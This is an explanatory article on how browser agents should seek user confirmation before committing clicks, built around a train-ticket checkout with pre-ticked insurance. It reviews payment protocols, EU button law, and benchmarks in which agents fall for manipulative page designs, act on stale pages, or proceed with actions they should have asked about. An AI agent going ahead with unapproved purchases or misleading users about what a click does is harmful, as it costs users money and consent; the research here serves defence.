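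OpenAI's guide includes a small sample program that shows how a developer could start building such a list. The agent fills in a visitor badge for Mira. Before each step, the software receives the proposed action as separate pieces of data: the kind of action (typing), the target (the name field) and the text ("Mira"). In the sample, code checks these values, but an application could instead show "Name: Mira" to a person.

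The final step is harder to present because the data for the proposed click on "Create badge" contain the button but not the name, which belonged to an earlier step. The sample's page-reading function doesn't supply the name either, since it returns the page's visible text and each element's label but not what someone has typed into a field. A request built from that reading would include a field called "Name" and a button called "Create badge", but not "Mira".

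The developer could instead keep a record of everything the agent has typed. On the ticket page, that record would contain the passenger's name but not the insurance, because the site had ticked the box and the agent never touched it. To catch values like this, the software has to read the form's current contents just before submission. (Building the request from the page's own data raises the further question of whether to trust the page.)

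A raw list would also include technical values, such as a session number or a code for the advertisement that brought the visitor to the site. These would give users more to read, and most users can't judge them. But hiding every technical value is risky, since a hidden field could sign the passenger up for a newsletter. The software therefore needs to translate the values that matter into plain words and keep the full list available.

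Even a complete and accurate list of a form's values wouldn't show who receives them. For example, a form on the rail company's site could send the passenger's details to a separate insurer. OpenAI covers this case for private data by requiring the confirmation request to name the recipient. The "check-box" message meets almost none of OpenAI's requirements.

OpenAI also forbids agents to guess private data and allows them to use only values the user has provided or authorized. Users can enforce this rule only if they know where each value came from. A list could show whether the user provided each value, the site filled it in or the agent chose it. This would also help the participant who wanted to see the agent's decisions and skip the obvious clicks.

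The table applies OpenAI's general guidance to forms and purchases. It adds two details to that guidance, unrequested items and later charges, which are easy to leave out of an otherwise accurate confirmation request.

| What to include | For a form | For a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What submitting does, such as "file the application" | That the click places an order |
| Recipient | The organization that gets the data, and the site's address | The seller, and any other company that gets money or data |
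| Contents | Each value, with private data clearly marked | Each item, with its date, quantity and price |
| Reason | Why the recipient needs the private data | How the order fits the user's instruction |
| Anything unrequested | Values that the site or the agent filled in | Extras, substitutes and preselected options |
| What happens later | Whether the user can correct or withdraw the form | The total with fees, renewals, and cancellation terms |

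The last row matters most for subscriptions. "Start the trial for €1" may accurately describe today's payment, and the page beside it may show €1 in large type. But if the trial becomes a €30 monthly charge after a week, the user has approved something different from a €1 purchase.

### Approving an order instead of a click

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced by Google Cloud, lets the user approve a purchase as a structured order from the seller rather than through a button. AP2's documentation explains that today's payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent pays instead, the seller and the bank can't tell whether the user authorized that particular purchase.

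AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a purchase works when the user is present. If the rail company took part, the ticket purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The rail company sends the agent a digitally signed order: one seat on the 9:10 for €54, travel insurance for €7, total €61. The signature makes any later change detectable.
2. The agent passes the order and the payment details to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that shows them to the user and asks for informed consent. The software behind this screen may not use a language model.
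3. The user approves, and the Trusted Surface returns two signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the rail company, and the Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the payment.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a credential for this purchase.
5. The rail company checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the order it issued, and then takes the payment.

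Both mandates contain a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact contents of the signed order. If anyone changes the total from €61 to €68 or adds a second passenger, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The user's approval therefore applies only to that order, and the user never has to interpret the label on the "Continue" button.

Earlier descriptions of AP2, such as PayPal's developer blog, call the approved order a "Cart Mandate". The merchant signs it to guarantee fulfillment, and the user signs it to approve the order. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for shopping through agents, has an equivalent "Checkout Object" that begins with a clear list of the items, according to AP2's comparison of the two protocols. UCP requires the mandate to contain the complete checkout, including the merchant's authorization, because it serves as lasting evidence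 of the user's consent.

AP2 also has a mode for when the user is away. The user approves limits in advance, such as one seat on the 9:10 for no more than €60, and the agent later signs the final order with its own key. The merchant has to check the order against every limit, so it would reject the €61 ticket. But if the fare were €50, the insurance would bring the total to €57 and the order would pass. To keep the insurance out, the user would also have to rule out extras in advance.

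AP2 leaves the contents of a signed order to other standards, so the signature doesn't guarantee that a subscription's renewal price appears prominently, or at all. Nor does it prove that the user read the order before approving it. AP2's designers also acknowledge that when the user is present, an ordinary checkout can often serve the same purpose, provided the merchant communicates directly with the trusted screen.

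AP2 is still developing. FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, reports that the protocol has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards. AP2 also has competitors. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), a guide from the payments news site PYMNTS, advises merchants not to wait for a winner because there probably won't be one. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing another open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses.

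Some companies are trying to connect the different systems. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that EMVCo, the body that sets technical standards for chip cards, is working on a way for companies in a card payment to look up what the consumer authorized an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information today, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes, so signed consent isn't yet part of the payment for most purchases.

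These protocols work only with shops that issue signed orders. On any other site, a browser agent faces an ordinary page with an ordinary button, whatever payment software the user has. AP2 also doesn't yet cover e-wallets or instant bank transfers, such as India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, which its roadmap lists as later additions. Payment protocols don't cover other committing actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or submitting a visa application.

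### Three requests for one train ticket

Suppose the rail company doesn't issue signed orders, so the agent has to prepare the request from the checkout page. A poor request, modeled on Google's sample code, would be:

> Confirmation required: Must click button.

The user can only guess what this means. Refusing is the sensible answer, but someone expecting a train ticket will probably assume the button is part of buying it.

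A more usual request would follow Google's sample instruction, in which the agent fills in the whole form and asks before the final click:

> I've found a seat on the 9:10 and entered your details. May I click "Continue" to complete the booking?

This wording is much better because the user learns that the click completes the booking. It still leaves out the price, the insurance and the recipient of the passenger's details. A careful user can find the €61 total if the page is open beside the request, but a user on a phone may see only these two sentences.

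A complete request would present the order line by line, with details such as the card number and refund terms invented for the example:

> **Place this order with the rail company?**
>
> - One seat on the 9:10 for Anna Berg: €54
> - Travel insurance: €7. **You didn't ask for this. The site selected it in advance.**
> - Total: €61, charged once to your card ending in 4417. **This is €1 over your limit.**
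> - The rail company will receive your name and email address to issue the ticket. The insurer will receive your name if you keep the insurance.
> - The fare is nonrefundable. The insurance doesn't renew.
>
> Options: *Remove the insurance and buy for €54* / *Buy as shown for €61* / *Show me the page* / *Don't buy*

The options in the prompt matter as much as the details. Here, one click removes the €7 insurance and approves the corrected order. With only "Allow" and "Deny", the user would have to reject the whole purchase and then explain what to change. After unticking the insurance box, the agent would have to check the form again, and ask again if the total was not €54.

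An agent may not be able to fill in every line of the request. The refund terms might be on another page, or the site might not list the insurer. The request should then include a line such as "I couldn't find the refund terms", so the user knows what is missing and can decide whether to look into it.

The complete request is also long, and a user who receives many like it may stop reading them. An expandable format, which a participant suggested to Cheng and colleagues, could help. The request could first show the total, the two warnings and the options, with the rest behind a "Details" button. The warnings should stay visible because they show where the order differs from what the user asked for.

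## Why is it hard to tell what a click will do?

An agent can write the complete request for the train ticket only if it knows that "Continue" places a €61 order, and no single part of the page contains that fact. The rail company's designers chose the button's label, while its programmers, and often other companies' programmers, wrote the scripts that respond to a click. The form carries values from earlier steps, and the company's server determines what happens to them. The agent can inspect some of this before it clicks and guess at more, but it cannot inspect the server.

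### Between the click and the charge

When an agent clicks a button, the browser uses event listeners to determine which event handlers to run, regardless of the button's label. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) examined about 15,000 of the million most popular websites. It found listeners on 91.48% of the sites it examined, with an average of 48.8 per site. Scripts from third parties, such as advertising and analytics companies, had installed 81.3% of the listeners, so much of the code that could respond to a user's actions doesn't come from the site's owner.

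Programmers can attach a listener, the code that runs in response to a click, to an element that contains the button, such as the whole order panel. It will still run when someone clicks "Continue", but an agent that inspects only the button would not find it. A browser's debugging tools can list the listeners on a page. To learn what they do, the agent would have to trace their code, which may fetch instructions from the server before doing anything else.

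If no script intervenes, the browser submits the form, including any hidden fields. An agent with access to the DOM can read those fields but may not understand them. The meaning of newsletter=yes is clear, but order=8841 only identifies a record on the server. The server stored the details of that order, such as the fare and the insurance, when the agent went through the earlier pages, so they aren't in the form.

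The form doesn't guarantee what the browser will send either, because a script can cancel the normal submission and send different data to a different address.

An agent can't see from the browser what the server will do after a click. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a site's temporary state, such as an open menu or the scroll position, from its persistent state, such as the server's records. Its agent explores a site by trying one path and backing out if it fails. Backing out stops working once a click has changed persistent state, so the agent needs to spot such clicks in advance.

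The software uses a rough rule to predict whether a click will cause a lasting change. Under this rule, buttons may cause one, links usually don't, and buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh" are harmless. After the click, the software checks the prediction against the network traffic. A GET request normally just retrieves data, while a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request probably changed something.

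The rule would correctly flag "Continue" on the ticket page, but it would also flag a "Continue" button that only shows the next few fields, and it would miss a plain link that cancels a booking. The network check is better evidence, but it comes too late for a confirmation request because the order has already been sent. For an ordinary form, the agent can read the method (GET or POST) before clicking, but POST doesn't prove that a click commits the user to anything, since many sites use it for searches and logins too.

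Sometimes a click's effect is unclear even afterwards. The software in *WebFovea* (2026) compares the page before and after each action and reports to the model whether anything changed. Its first version ignored embedded frames, which are separate pages displayed inside the main page. When a click inside a frame worked, the software reported "no detectable change" and the model abandoned an action that had succeeded. Shops often put card fields in such frames, so an agent with this flaw might pay, treat the payment as failed, and try again.

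### Typed text can leave before anyone submits it

Listeners also respond to typing, so a script can send a field's text to a server after each key press without visibly changing the page. Munir and colleagues found that third parties had installed listeners capable of capturing keystrokes on 38.52% of the sites. On at least 3.18%, the captured text went to a third party's server. The researchers also found companies using email addresses for marketing when the person had typed the address into a form but never submitted it.

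These results support OpenAI's rule that an agent should ask before it types sensitive data. After typing a passport number, the agent can't easily tell whether the page has already sent it. On most sites the number would probably stay in the browser until the form is submitted, but the agent shouldn't promise that when it asks for confirmation.

### What the law requires of an order button

In the European Union, the law gives one kind of button label a fixed meaning. Under Article 8 of the consumer rights directive, *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), an online trader must prominently display details including the product's main characteristics, the total price and the duration of the contract directly before the consumer places an order. The order button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If it doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

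UK regulations contain the same rule. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) notes that traders usually prefer a shorter label, such as "pay now".

*Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, dealt with a button much like the one on the ticket page. In 2018, a consumer used Booking.com to reserve four double rooms at a German hotel. The consumer clicked "I'll reserve", entered the guests' names and clicked "complete booking", but didn't turn up. The hotel demanded €2,240 in cancellation fees and went to court. To decide whether the consumer had knowingly accepted a duty to pay, the German judge asked the Court of Justice whether he could consider the whole ordering process or only the button.

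The CJEU decided that only the words on the button count. It reasoned that consumers shouldn't have to work out from the circumstances that a click commits them to pay, and that changing a few words on a button puts very little burden on a trader. It left the German judge to decide whether "complete booking" was clear enough in German. That judge had already expressed doubts, because people also use "booking" for a free reservation.

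A compliant label is useful evidence to an agent that a click will commit the user to pay. *Order button on e-commerce website must clearly convey obligation to pay* (2022), a consumer advice page from ECC Netherlands, gives "Buy now" as an acceptable wording. Software could keep a list of such phrases in each language and always stop at them, without relying on a model's judgment.

A missing label is much weaker evidence. The ticket site breaks the rule by putting "Continue" on its final button, so an agent that knows the rule and assumes the site follows it might wrongly expect another page. The directive exempts passenger transport from most of its provisions but not from this one, so the user might have a good case for getting the money back. They might also have a good case for recovering the insurance payment, since the directive entitles consumers to a refund of extras sold through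 pre-ticked boxes. But they would have to claim the money after the €61 had left their account.

The rule doesn't require the button to show the amount, so "Pay now" is a lawful label for either €54 or €61. It also doesn't cover buttons that send a message, delete a file or submit a free visa application, because these actions create no duty to pay. The directive doesn't protect businesses buying from other businesses, and shops outside the EU and the UK may follow different rules.

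### What the agent can find out about the ticket

Before it clicks, the agent can know what is in the browser. It can read each field's value and see that the button is active, the insurance box is ticked, and the form will go by POST to the rail company's address. It can also add €54 and €7 and compare the total with the limit. These facts hold only while the page stays the same, so *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes checking for changes immediately before each action.

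The agent has to infer whether "Continue" places the order. A displayed total, a saved card and a progress bar at its last step would all suggest that it does, although the legal rule about button labels suggests otherwise. The agent could look for more evidence on the site's help pages. If it is still unsure, it should tell the user "This probably places the order" and ask for confirmation, because an unnecessary question is less harmful than an unwanted ticket.

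An agent cannot determine in advance what the server will do after a click. A rail company might pass the passenger's email address to an insurer, add a fee that the page didn't show, or reject the order because someone else has just bought the last seat. The agent can tell the user what the company promises about fees and refunds in its terms, but not whether the company will keep those promises.

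### WebGuard: predicting the risk of a click

A model can still try to predict a click's effect from the page as a whole. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, built a dataset to test how well this works on real websites. It contains 4,939 actions from 193 sites in 22 domains. Each action has one of three labels:

- **SAFE:** trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it.
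- **LOW:** minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart or logging out.
- **HIGH:** significant or irreversible effects, or effects that may involve other people, money or the law, such as sending an email, posting a review or scheduling a test drive.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, filling in forms where necessary to reach the final button. Even they sometimes had to carry out an action to judge its risk. They did this only when they couldn't tell any other way, and they could correct the label after seeing the result. Three reviewers then checked the data, which contains roughly 1,100 HIGH, 2,300 LOW and 1,600 SAFE actions.

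The scheme's SAFE label for unposted text is correct only if typing has no effect outside the page, but Munir and colleagues found that it sometimes does.

In the test, a model received either a screenshot with a box around the target or the page's accessibility tree, and had to choose the right label. Without special training, GPT-4o averaged 57.5% accuracy, and every model except GPT-4o-mini caught fewer than 60% of the HIGH actions in every part of the test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 26% to 51%. GPT-4o-mini caught 56% to 80%, but mislabeled about half of all actions.

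Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the actions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of HIGH actions it caught rose from 20% to 76%. It still missed about one in four. The rate depended heavily on how familiar the site was:

| Test set | Actions | Accuracy | HIGH actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on sites from the training data | 495 | 86.7% | 16.8% |
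| New sites in familiar domains | 650 | 87.8% | 9.8% |
| Rarely visited sites | 143 | 84.6% | 14.0% |
| New domains (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 75.2% | 33.2% |

The last row is the most worrying because people send messages and publish posts on social sites. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 5% miss rate unacceptable for payments and legal commitments.

The models also made the opposite mistake. In one example, a model rated a "Checkout" button HIGH when it only led to the next step of a booking. On the ticket page, a button with a harmless label spends money. A model that relies on labels will ask for unnecessary confirmation before clicking "Checkout" and may fail to ask before buying the ticket.

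Training also had a drawback for confirmation requests. The untrained models had to reason about the likely outcome before choosing a label, but the trained ones output only the label. A "HIGH" label is enough to make the software stop at "Continue", but the user can't tell from it why the software stopped.

### What newer tests found

These results are from 2025, with models from that year. Later tests show that predicting consequences is still difficult, but they measure somewhat different things, so their scores can't simply replace WebGuard's.

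*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests how well models can check actions in desktop programs. Each model receives the user's instruction, the screen and a proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model was right on 79.9% of 324 actions, but it did much worse on actions from tasks in which the danger came from the state of the computer, such as a conflicting file or a protected setting.

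An agent also carried out 45 such tasks from start to finish. Without a checker, it completed 17 of them (37.8%) unsafely. The best checker, despite its respectable score on single actions, reduced that number only to 15 (33.3%).

Other researchers train models to predict the next screen. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for phones. Its model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about what an action would do, compared with 65.1% for a far larger general model. This is an improvement, but random guessing would get about half of such questions right.

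An accurate prediction can also leave out the one fact that matters. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) had people judge 3,000 predictions by ten open models about what web actions would do, and the judges found 86.1% of them plausible. But in the cases that called for a question or a refusal, the predictions included only 23% to 38% of the evidence that should have decided them. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a software update would install but left out that it came from an unverified source. Similarly, on the ticket page, "The booking will be completed" is true but omits the insurance.

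Hu and colleagues also tested whether models choose correctly between going ahead, asking the user and refusing. In a set of 300 cases, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recognized 14.6% of those where they should have asked, and Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 4.9%. The three models allowed between 4% and 13% of the actions they should have asked about or refused. The setups differed between companies, so these results aren't a fair ranking, and newer models may do better. The results still suggest that knowing when to ask is a separate skill from recognizing danger.

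Special training raised the first score to 92.7% and eliminated unsafe go-aheads on the same 300 cases. But the improvement did not hold up on 30 sets of three closely matched cases that Hu and colleagues wrote, each case with a different correct answer. The trained system got all three right in only 8.9% of the sets, while an ordinary small Llama model did so in 73.3%. The trained system had apparently learned which kinds of situation usually call for a question, rather than how to tell what the user had permitted.

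### Veer: correcting the page before the click

All of these systems judge the proposed action. On the ticket page, though, the user wants the order button clicked, and the problem is a box that the site ticked earlier. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes Veer, a system designed for this situation. The paper's example is a checkout where the shop has automatically added a warranty.

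Veer sits between the agent and the browser and works like this:

1. It extracts what the user has authorized from the original instruction. Each permission must quote words from that instruction, and nothing on a web page can add to the list.
2. When the agent proposes an action, Veer combines the current page with facts it has kept from earlier pages and predicts what the action would commit the user to.
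3. It classes the result as authorized, unauthorized or uncertain. If it is uncertain, Veer gathers more evidence. It doesn't release an action that it can't resolve.
4. For an unauthorized result, it specifies which part of the page's state is responsible, what that state should be instead, and what progress it must preserve.
5. It plans the whole correction before touching the page, then carries it out step by step and checks the effect of each step.
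6. Once the page is in the right state, the agent takes over again.

For the ticket, Veer would untick the insurance, check that the passenger's name and the train were still in place, and return control to the agent. The agent could then make a simple request to confirm a €54 ticket.

Yang and colleagues tested Veer on two sets of simulated websites with manipulative designs. A safe completion means that the agent finished the task without the manipulation succeeding. The main results, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, were:

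| Test | Cases | Manipulation succeeded: no defense / Veer | Safe completion: no defense / Veer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one manipulative design | 88 | 29.5% / 4.5% | 60.2% / 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several at once | 68 | 54.4% / 14.7% | 38.2% / 67.6% |
| WebDecept | 315 | 37.5% / 0.3% | 28.6% / 41.0% |

The test closest to the ticket page is a group of 45 WebDecept tasks in which the shop slips a donation into the cart. The undefended agent paid for the donation 37 times, and the agent with Veer never paid for it.

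Veer's completion rate on WebDecept is low partly because 90 of the benchmark's cases have no defined safe way to finish. On the other 225, its safe completion rate was 57.3%, slightly above the 54.2% for SafePred, a rival system that predicts consequences and makes the agent replan. Veer had a larger advantage in preventing manipulation, with no attempts succeeding, compared with 19.6% under SafePred.

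When Yang and colleagues made Veer block bad actions instead of correcting the page, safe completions on the first test fell from 85.2% to 50.0%, mostly because the agent no longer finished its tasks. A user who can only press "Deny" may also be left with an unfinished task. Removing the facts kept from earlier pages lowered the rate from 85.2% to 77.3%.

Veer's corrections are also clicks, so it has to predict their effects too. Of the 42 corrective actions it carried out in the first test, most switched something off or declined an offer, but six were clicks on a "save" button. Veer checks the page after each step, which catches a correction that didn't work but can't undo one that had an unexpected effect elsewhere. Veer also depends on a clear instruction, and one like "Book me a train" doesn't settle whether the user wants insurance.

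Some manipulation still succeeded, including every attempt in one group of three news tasks with confusing designs, both with and without Veer. Yang and colleagues also exclude effects that depend entirely on hidden server-side state, because Veer can only analyze what appears in the browser and change what the browser can reach. If the rail company adds a €3 fee after it receives the order, Veer cannot remove it.

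## What if the page changes before the click?

An agent predicts what a click will do from the page as it was when the agent last read it. Ordinary web pages keep changing after that, as late advertisements load, prices refresh and promotions rotate. According to Playwright's documentation, there is no general way to tell when a page has finished loading. On the ticket page, the agent may read a fare of €54, spend several seconds working out its next step, and click "Continue" after the fare has gone up.

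### The check-to-use gap

The check-to-use gap is the time between the observation or approval an action relies on and the action itself. Security engineers know the problem from operating systems. A program checks that it may open the file with a certain name, but that name could refer to a different file by the time the program opens it. To prevent this, the program can keep a direct reference to the file instead of relying on its name, or check and open the file in a single uninterruptible operation. Browsers don't give agents such an operation, because a site's scripts keep running while the model plans.

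*Atomicity for Agents*, a March 2026 paper from Ohio State University, gives an exact condition for failure. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and s₂ its state when the action runs. Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The action fails if

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

A page change matters here only if the same action now refers to something else. If a news ticker moves on while "Continue" and the fare stay as they were, the click still refers to the same thing.

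Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The gap grows when an agent sends several actions in one turn, because the last action is still based on the screenshot taken before the first.

The gap can also span several steps, as when an agent reads the fare in the search results and places the order three pages later. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this longer gap in agents that check something with one tool and rely on the result in a later step. Across 66 tasks, three fixes combined only reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

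### Late advertisements, new prices and expired codes

*Atomicity for Agents* divides page changes into three kinds:

- **Layout changes** add, move or cover elements. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loaded after the rest of the page and overlapped the spot where a reader would click to continue. An agent that had already chosen that spot would open the advertiser's page.
- **Data changes** replace a value and leave the layout alone. A fare, an account balance or the number of items in stock can refresh while the button beside it stays the same.
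- **Expiry** makes a step invalid after a certain time, as with a one-time login code or a CAPTCHA with a countdown.

Expiry doesn't fit the formal condition neatly, since the field and the digits are unchanged but the server no longer accepts them. It also tends to do less harm. Usually the agent gets an error message and tries again, although one that is always slower than the countdown could keep trying forever.

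All three of these changes are normal web behavior, but a dishonest site could time any of them to mislead an agent. A person can usually stop before clicking if an advertisement slides under the cursor, but an agent working from an old screenshot can't see it move.

### Ten agents on fourteen changing pages

The Ohio State researchers built a benchmark called DynWeb to test how agents handle page changes. Its nine constructed pages change on a fixed schedule. In one, the agent must buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500, then raises the price to $700 while the agent is planning. On other pages, a subscription pop-up covers a link, an item sells out, or a login code expires.

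The researchers added five cases on real websites: the rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, Apple's share price on Yahoo Finance, the bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that other people were editing. They ran ten open-source agents, including sample agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, on all 14 cases.

| Kind of change | Cases | Seven agents that click coordinates | Three agents that click elements |
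|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | Failed all 5 | Failed none |
| Data | 7 | Failed all 7 | Failed all 7 |
| Expiry | 2 | Failed both | Failed both |

These results show that the failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. The researchers timed the changes on the constructed pages to happen while an agent was planning. Some of the real cases also had a strict standard. For example, an agent failed if it reported a bitcoin price a few seconds old, which few users would mind. Faster models would act before some of the countdowns ended, but a page could still change while they were planning.

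*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 agent software failures recorded outside the laboratory to evidence that didn't match the live interface. Out-of-date evidence was only one of several causes of these mismatches, so page changes account for fewer than 88 of the failures.

### Why an element click misses a new price

Unlike a coordinate click, an element click still lands on "Continue" if the button has moved. If the button has disappeared, the click normally fails with an error instead of landing on something else. An agent that reads the page's structure but clicks by position doesn't get this protection. One such agent, Midscene, failed every layout case.

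Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists the checks that the library runs before it clicks an element. The reference must match exactly one element, which must be visible, enabled and in the same place for two consecutive animation frames. No other element may block the click. If an advertisement covers "Continue", Playwright waits until the advertisement goes away or the time limit runs out.

All of these tests concern the button. If the fare above it rises from €54 to €63, "Continue" is still visible, enabled and in place, so Playwright clicks it.

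Playwright is designed to tolerate some changes, even to the button itself. In its own example, a site disables the "Sign Up" button while checking a user name, then replaces it with a new one that works. Playwright waits and clicks the replacement. That suits a programmer testing a website, but an agent acting on a user's approval would need to know that the new button does the same thing as the one the user approved.

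Browser makers have begun adding checks on a click's target. The agent code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, has a step named "TimeOfUseValidation". Before a coordinate click, it compares the page or embedded frame at that point with the one the agent last observed there, and returns an error if they don't match. If the agent has no earlier observation, the code skips the comparison, and a programmer's comment leaves open what should happen instead. Chromium also has error codes for a target that has disappeared, changed or become covered. None of these checks is designed to detect a new fare elsewhere on the page.

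### Checking the page just before acting

The remedy in *Atomicity for Agents* covers the rest of the page as well as the target:

1. When the agent observes the page, the software starts two monitors that browsers provide. One records new or missing elements, changed text, and changed attributes such as a link's address or a button's disabled state. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
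2. The monitors keep running while the model plans.
3. Immediately before the action, the software reads their records.
4. If the records are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user that the page has changed.

The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if even one run went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. On its own, a written warning to be careful about page updates made no difference. It couldn't have helped much, since the model can't detect a change that comes after its last screenshot.

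The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each turn, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last look at the records and the click. For a fare that refreshes every 30 seconds, shortening the gap from 6.5 to 0.13 seconds would reduce the chance of a refresh during the gap from about 22% to 0.4%.

The researchers also tried to hit the remaining gap on purpose. They estimated that planning took between 10 and 15 seconds. If every duration in that range is equally likely, a well-timed change has at most a 0.13/5 = 2.6% chance of landing in the gap. The change landed there in two of 1,000 trials with a fixed time and three of 1,000 with a random time.

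An agent can't close the gap completely without help from the browser. The paper suggests that browsers could freeze a small part of the page during a click, or let the agent attach a condition to a click and reject the click if the condition no longer holds. An agent could then tell the browser to click "Continue" only if the total is still €54.

The perfect score means that no wrong action got through, but software that canceled every click would get the same score, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks the protected agent finished.

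The monitors also miss some changes. They can't detect changes inside an embedded frame from another site, such as a card form supplied by a payment company. They record changes to a page's text and attributes, but not to the current state of a form control, so a script could tick the insurance box again by setting its "checked" property without leaving a record. The software should therefore read the form's values again before the click.

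Desktop programs often have no DOM to monitor, so Xu compares screenshots instead. Just before a click, the software takes a new screenshot and compares it with the old one, both in a small square around the target and across the rest of the screen. This takes less than 0.1 seconds but misses invisible changes, such as a new destination for a form's data.

The software could also miss a new fare. Outside the square, it stops only if more than 0.2% of the pixels change, which is about 4,100 pixels on the 1920 by 1080 screen used in the tests. Two new digits in a price would change perhaps a few hundred pixels.

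### When harmless changes stop the agent

Many pages change every few seconds in ways unrelated to the user's task. *Atomicity for Agents* acknowledges that advertisements and other changing content can cause unnecessary pauses and alerts, but doesn't measure how often. On Yahoo Finance, the share price refreshes every few seconds, so a model that plans for 10 seconds would find a change on almost every turn.

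Xu had no needless stops in 30 ordinary trials. That is encouraging for a quiet desktop, though the result would still be possible if the true rate of needless stops were nearly 10%. A shopping page would be a harder test because a 300-by-250-pixel advertisement covers 3.6% of the screen, and a new picture in it could far exceed the 0.2% limit.

The agent can handle some page changes without involving the user. If an advertisement has moved the button, for example, the agent can look again and plan a new click. But if the page keeps changing, the agent might keep planning without ever acting.

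A narrower check would avoid most of these stops by comparing only what the action depends on. For the ticket, that means the target, the train, the passenger, the total and the form's other values. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to payments and messages. Its software compares the approved recipient and amount with the outgoing request and asks again if they differ.

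The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which values to check. If they leave out the fare conditions, a refundable ticket could become nonrefundable without setting off the check. For a committing action, it seems safest to compare every value in the form and everything named in the confirmation request, and to ignore the rest of the page.

*Atomicity for Agents* also suggests having a model judge after each action whether the result matches the intention. This would catch a click that opened the wrong menu, but it requires another model call and comes too late to stop a mistaken order.

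### The user's answer takes longer than the model's

A confirmation request makes the gap between observation and click much longer, because the user has to read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which median decision times ranged from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds across four interfaces, and the more detailed requests took longer. If the model needs 6.5 seconds and the user 33, the gap is about 40 seconds. A user who has left the agent working might not answer for an hour.

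A more detailed confirmation request helps the user decide, but it also gives the page more time to change while they read. The long wait makes checking the whole page for changes less practical too. For example, an advertisement that refreshes every 30 seconds would change during about one in five of the agent's planning periods, but during every approval that takes longer than 30 seconds.

The software therefore needs to check the page again after the user says yes. Google's sample instruction has the model get the latest screen at that point, but its sample code for flagged clicks takes a new screenshot only after the click.

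A new screenshot helps only if the agent compares it with what the user approved. A model that sees a fare of €63 and a recent "yes" in the conversation might carry on without checking that the user approved that fare. The model also needs several seconds to study the new screen, and the page could change again in that time. Ordinary software could make the final comparison more quickly and click at once if everything matches. If anything doesn't, the agent can go back to the model or the user. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the details of an action change after the user has reviewed it.

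### A fare that rises during approval

Suppose the agent has unticked the insurance and asks, "Buy one seat on the 9:10 for €54?" After 20 seconds, the site raises the fare to €58 and updates the page. At 33 seconds, the user approves the purchase based on the request, which still shows €54.

Without a new check, the agent clicks "Continue" and buys the ticket for €58. An element click makes no difference, because the button hasn't changed. With a new check, the right response depends on what the agent finds:

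| What has changed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| An advertisement has moved "Continue" | Find the button again and click it |
| The insurance box is ticked again | Untick it, and continue if the total is €54 |
| The fare is €58 | Show both prices and ask again |
| The fare is €63 | Don't buy, and tell the user that the fare is over the limit |
| The fare is €49 | Buy, if the train and ticket conditions are the same |
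| The seat is no longer available | Tell the user and look for another |

The €58 fare is the debatable case, since the user's original instruction allowed up to €60. But the user was asked to confirm €54, and might have preferred a later train if they had known about the increase. The agent could avoid asking again by first asking, "Buy for €54, or for up to €60 if the fare changes while you decide?" A "yes" would then cover €58 but not €63.

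Some sites hold a seat or a fare for a few minutes. The confirmation request should then include the deadline, so the user knows the price may change if they answer late.

None of these checks will catch a new fare that is on the rail company's server but not yet on the page.

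## Who should write the description the user approves?

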